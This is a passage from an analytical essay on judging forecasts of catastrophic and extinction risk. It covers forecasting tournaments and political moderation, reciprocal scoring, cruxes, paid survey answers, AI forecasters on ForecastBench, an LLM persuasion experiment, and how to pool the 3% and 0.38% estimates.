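Ideology seems to make little difference to accuracy. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast global trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Their politics and their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were weak predictors of their accuracy. Intellectual humility (recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge) predicted accuracy more consistently. Humble forecasters revised their predictions more often and were better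 at judging how uncertain they should be. Choosing forecasters from one's own party therefore probably does little to improve accuracy.

In the same tournament, the less accurate forecasters tended to give generally pessimistic reasons. That isn't much evidence against people who warn of extinction, because someone can expect most things to improve and still see a small chance of disaster.

### Whether forecasting moderates political views

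Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes (2019) tested whether taking part in a forecasting tournament changes people's politics. Partisans tend to speak in extremes, predicting, for example, that Trump will start a ruinous trade war or that he will save American factory workers. The psychologists hypothesized that people who have to turn such claims into probabilities will become more moderate, and will think the other side more moderate too, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018).

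In *Why good forecasters become better people*, Harford (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned volunteers either to make forecasts or to a control group. One question was whether Trump would announce a withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in his first 100 days. By the end, the forecasters had more moderate views on various policies than the control group and were less inclined to see their opponents as extremists. Harford suggests that forecasters discover how little they can explain, and that they have to imagine how the outcome they don't expect might happen.

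Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who chose to forecast with people who didn't. But the company Good Judgment describes the moderate group as participants who "actively engaged" in forecasting during a two-year tournament. If the analysis left out people assigned to forecast who gave up, the most dogmatic may have dropped out, and the rest would look moderate without having changed. When one party is right about a question, its supporters also become less accurate by moving toward the middle, so moderation isn't the same as accuracy. Even if tournaments do make people more moderate, few voters will spend months in one.

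Showing forecasters diverse views doesn't seem to help. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare* (Chen, 2023) analyzed the first year of a three-year tournament with 518 members of the public. After making their own forecasts, participants saw those of five supposed teammates, which Chen had adapted from experts' answers to be either similar to one another or diverse. Seeing diverse forecasts didn't make people more accurate. Those who saw similar forecasts revised their own more often and afterward felt warmer toward conservatives. Because everyone made forecasts, the study doesn't test whether forecasting itself makes people more moderate.

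### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its questions about 2100, pays forecasters to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organizers recruit people with strong records and split them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess at its answer is her own best guess at the truth.

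Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may all settle on an answer that takes no work. In an example from the paper, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Any of these answers wins if all three give it, so they might as well all say zero. But if they know that one of them always does the serious modeling, and they expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win.

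Conformity is harder to prevent. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster cares partly about being close to the truth and partly about the prize. Her best report is then an average:

report = (weight on truth × her own estimate + weight on prize × the answer she expects from others) ÷ (sum of the two weights)

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is 3%, expects the other team to say 0.38%, and cares three times as much about winning a prize for matching that team's forecast as about the truth. She should report (3 + 3 × 0.38) ÷ 4, or about 1%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 0.38%. An outsider would see that her forecast was close to the other team's and might conclude that she agreed with it.

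Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. That is reasonable for questions about next year's elections, but the dispute over extinction is largely about whether short-range accuracy is any evidence of accuracy about 2100. The forecaster also has a reason to leave out information that the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help if its members have read an argument and rejected it.

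The method did well in an experiment in June 2021. The researchers asked 1,284 people for ten forecasts about the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly split participants into three groups and told each group a different rule for awarding $100 prizes: best Brier scores, forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, or a lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the lottery group's average, so lower is better. It also includes 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions.

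| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

On a second measure, which also accounted for participants' stated uncertainty, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51). Still, people who tried to predict a panel's forecasts came almost as close to the truth as people who tried to predict the truth itself, but that panel was the most accurate group in the experiment. Nobody knows whether any panel is accurate about extinction, so trying to predict a panel's forecasts could just as well lead forecasters away from the truth.

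A second trial shows how this could happen. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 and the number that each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Reported deaths were almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021 alone. Two groups can work separately and agree on much while making the same large mistake, perhaps because they read the same models and news.

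After the trial, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at only 15%. The temptation to do so could be stronger on questions about extinction, where a forecaster's own estimate may be eight times the one she expects from the other team.

When forecasters are scored on how well they predict another team's forecasts, the choice of that team determines what the score measures. If both teams are superforecasters, a good score shows that someone knows how superforecasters think. If worried experts and skeptics predict each other's forecasts, the score shows how well each side understands the other. Neither score shows whose forecasts are right, but *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a research proposal, calls for tournaments that also hold forecasters accountable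 for short-term accuracy, which would at least expose some of the mistakes that both teams share.

### Cruxes agreed in advance

Forecasters who disagree about 2100 can still agree on a crux, a question that will be answered by 2030 and whose answer would change their long-term forecasts. Before anyone knows the answer, they write down the exact question, the deadline, who will judge it, and what each of them will believe in either case. This makes it harder to explain the result away.

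A reader can use these commitments to check whether a forecaster is consistent. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gives a crux event a 20% chance and says she would raise her forecast to 10% if it happened. Her present forecast has to be the weighted average of her two possible later ones, so if the event doesn't happen she should drop to:

(3 − 0.2 × 10) ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%

If the deadline passes without the event and the forecaster still says 3%, either something else raised her estimate in the meantime or she isn't revising as she promised. The same arithmetic can be used to identify a skeptic who said a certain result would alarm him but didn't raise his estimate when it happened.

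Cruxes are unlikely to bring forecasters into agreement. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the best crux was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters by only about 5%. People who write their own cruxes can also choose events that are unlikely to embarrass them. Cruxes seem more useful for checking whether forecasters change their minds when they said they would.

### Paying the public for correct answers

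Partisans may tell a pollster things they don't believe because the answer makes their party look good. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock et al., 2015) tested this by asking Americans factual questions on which the parties usually disagree, such as how unemployment had changed under a president. Paying for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for the answer "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) also found that payment reduced partisan bias in answers about the economy.

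Paying people for correct answers can narrow the gap between parties even when people don't know the truth. Suppose a Republican thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer favorable to her party is correct, and giving that answer is worth 30 cents to her. If a correct answer pays $1, the favorable answer is worth 0.4 × $1 + $0.30, or 70 cents, and the unfavorable one is worth 60 cents, so she gives the favorable one. If a correct answer pays $2, the two are worth $1.10 and $1.20, so she switches. If a correct answer pays $1 but "don't know" pays 75 cents, she chooses "don't know."

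Her belief is the same in all three cases, and it is mostly a guess. The effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that many real partisans are also mostly guessing, and that the two parties agree more often because neither knows the answer than because both do. Payment has another weakness when experts have a well-known view. Someone who thinks the experts are wrong may still give their answer because she expects the researchers to count it as correct.

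Researchers can't pay for correct answers about extinction by 2100, but they could pay for accurate forecasts about AI that they can check within a year, such as scores on a difficult test, and see whether the gap between the parties shrinks. If it did, some of the partisan gap in AI polls might also be cheerleading. But nobody pays people to be accurate when they vote or argue with friends, so the unpaid answers may better predict what they will do.

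### Messengers who break party expectations

A warning should carry more weight when it comes from someone whose party tends to dismiss the danger. Suppose a Democratic senator has a 60% chance of warning about AI if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't, while a Republican senator's chances are 30% and 10%. By Bayes' rule, the Democrat's warning multiplies a listener's odds that the danger is real by 1.5, and the Republican's by 3.

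Campaigners know this and look for such people. If 50 Republican senators each had an independent 10% chance of warning about a danger that wasn't real, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.5%. A listener who hears only from the one senator a campaign has found therefore learns almost nothing. She would learn much more from knowing how many senators agree.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested how unexpected opinions affect people's feelings about the parties. Each of 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue, stated a position on it, and discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly chose which party the chatbot spoke for and whether it agreed with the participant.

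Before the conversation, participants felt 47.5 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other on a 100-point scale. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, talking to one from the other party that agreed reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mostly because participants felt warmer toward the other party. Talking to one from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because they felt colder toward their own party. Among Republicans, only the chatbot from the other party that agreed with them had a statistically significant effect.

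Participants' own positions didn't become more moderate or more extreme. They enjoyed the unexpected conversations less than the agreeable one with their own side. When Kim and colleagues questioned 1,627 of them again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

These results suggest that an unexpected messenger can briefly improve feelings between the parties without persuading anyone. They don't show whether such a messenger makes a forecast more believable, because the chatbots gave policy opinions, not forecasts. A chatbot speaking for Republicans is also a weak substitute for a Republican who risks her career by speaking up.

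Some evidence suggests that disagreement has more effect when it comes from one's own side. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with about 3,275 people in Britain and the United States. Those who read a counterargument from a supporter of their own party ended up less polarized than those who read one from an opponent or from someone with no party. The effect was only marginally significant after the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run, but it is consistent with the vaccine experiment in which corrections worked only when they came from leaders of the participant's own party.

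### Keeping forecasting bodies out of elections

The reaction to *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden suggests that an organization that publishes forecasts of catastrophe will keep more trust if it doesn't endorse candidates. It could also avoid taking positions on policy and let others use its forecasts to argue for or against a law. The drawback is that the people who understand a forecast best may also have the most useful views on what to do about it.

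Neutrality doesn't win over people who already distrust the organization, though no experiment described here tested this. It also can't stop critics from calling the organization partisan or pointing to its donors and its staff's political contributions.

### AI systems as referees

An AI system has no social circle to offend, and it can build a forecasting record in a few weeks that would take a person years. The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with people in a continuing test called ForecastBench. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that the test issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or forecast them. A program uses public data to generate the rest, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a particular 30-day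 period. Because people and AI systems answer different sets of questions, the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty.

In the fall of 2025, superforecasters had a score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101, where lower is better. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. But by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison depends on how well the institute adjusts for question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with them for the fall.

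This makes AI a strong candidate for judging short-range questions, including cruxes. As with human forecasters, nobody can check whether its accuracy extends to 2100. Its forecasts may not be independent either. In the 2025 results, one leading model mostly copied the platforms' forecasts when it had access to them, matching them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A model that answers a question about extinction may similarly be repeating estimates by experts and superforecasters from its training data. Averaging its answer with theirs would then count the same opinions twice. And when the question is how dangerous AI is, the company that built the model has a stake in the answer.

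Voters would also have to accept the referee. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held economic beliefs that most economists reject, for example that rent control makes affordable housing better and more plentiful. They discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some of them read a warning:

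| Warning | Average drop in the mistaken belief (0-to-4 scale) | Loss of effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favors the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% without a warning to 22% with the stronger warning. Those who read it stayed engaged, writing more and arguing harder. Another group read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party, and this made no detectable difference. People therefore seem to have resisted because they thought the chatbot favored the other party, not because they thought it might be wrong.

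The researchers chose true facts about Altman to suit each audience. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund. Giving to both parties evidently doesn't make a company look neutral, because critics can tell each side only about the gift to the other party.

ChatGPT kept about three-quarters of its persuasive effect despite an accusation of bias, which suggests that a distrusted source can still persuade. But it was defending positions on which most economists agree. A system that put the risk of extinction at 1% would have no such consensus behind it, so an accusation of bias might reduce its effect more.

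### A procedure for 3% and 0.38%

A reader comparing the experts' 3% with the superforecasters' 0.38% can start with each group's track record. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions with known answers, and that accuracy had no clear link with beliefs about long-term risk. These results give the reader little reason to discard either figure or to give one much more weight than the other.

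The next step is to combine the forecasts into one number. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's forecast, because individual errors partly cancelled out. Combining two groups' medians should improve accuracy less, since taking each group's median has already removed much of the individual error.

The simplest rule is to add the two figures and divide by two, which gives 1.69%, or about 1.7%. Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. She turns each probability into odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability:

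√(3/97 × 0.38/99.62) = 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.1%

With eight billion people alive, the first answer amounts to about 135 million expected deaths and the second to about 86 million. Both answers use the same two forecasts, so the difference of nearly 50 million comes entirely from the rule.

The simple average is right if she thinks one of the two figures is correct and each is equally likely to be. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both groups are trying to interpret the same evidence and each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it. The geometric mean is the midpoint in terms of ratios, at nearly three times the lower figure and about a third of the higher one.

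Each rule also has a mathematical advantage. With the geometric mean, she gets the same result whether she pools the forecasts before or after both groups update on new evidence. If that evidence multiplies the odds of extinction by ten, she gets 9.8% either way, while the simple average gives 14.7% if she pools first and 13.6% if she pools afterward. The simple average has the advantage when she adds risks together. As long as each group's own figures add up, her average forecast of extinction from AI plus her average for all other causes equals her average for extinction from any cause. This generally isn't true of geometric means.

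The rules also respond very differently to extreme forecasts:

| Forecasts to pool | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 3% and 0.038% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 3% and 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 3%, 0.38% and 20% | 7.8% | 3.0% |

When the lower of two forecasts falls to a tenth of its value, the simple average hardly moves, while the geometric mean drops by more than two-thirds. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. A single very high forecast can dominate the simple average.

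For a voter who wants to know how many deaths to expect, the simple average seems the better choice. The two camps start from different views of how the world changes, so it is more natural to suppose that one view is roughly right than that the truth is in between. The average of 1.7% is still a rough figure, since giving the experts three-quarters of the weight would raise it to 2.3% and giving them a quarter would lower it to 1.0%.

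Pooling forecasts can't correct a mistake that both groups make. Both underestimated how well AI systems would do on four tests, and the average probability they gave to the actual results was about 17%, still far too low. Both also underestimated the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their pooled forecast would have been $4.00 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50.

A voter who pools forecasts must also decide whose to include. The 20% in the last row of the table is the final median of the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration. Adding it more than quadruples the simple average, a much bigger change than switching pooling rules makes. It also mixes two questions, because those participants were forecasting existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. A voter who looked at the numbers first could get almost any answer she liked by choosing which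 groups count as experts. She can guard against this by choosing the question, the groups, their weights and the pooling rule before she looks.
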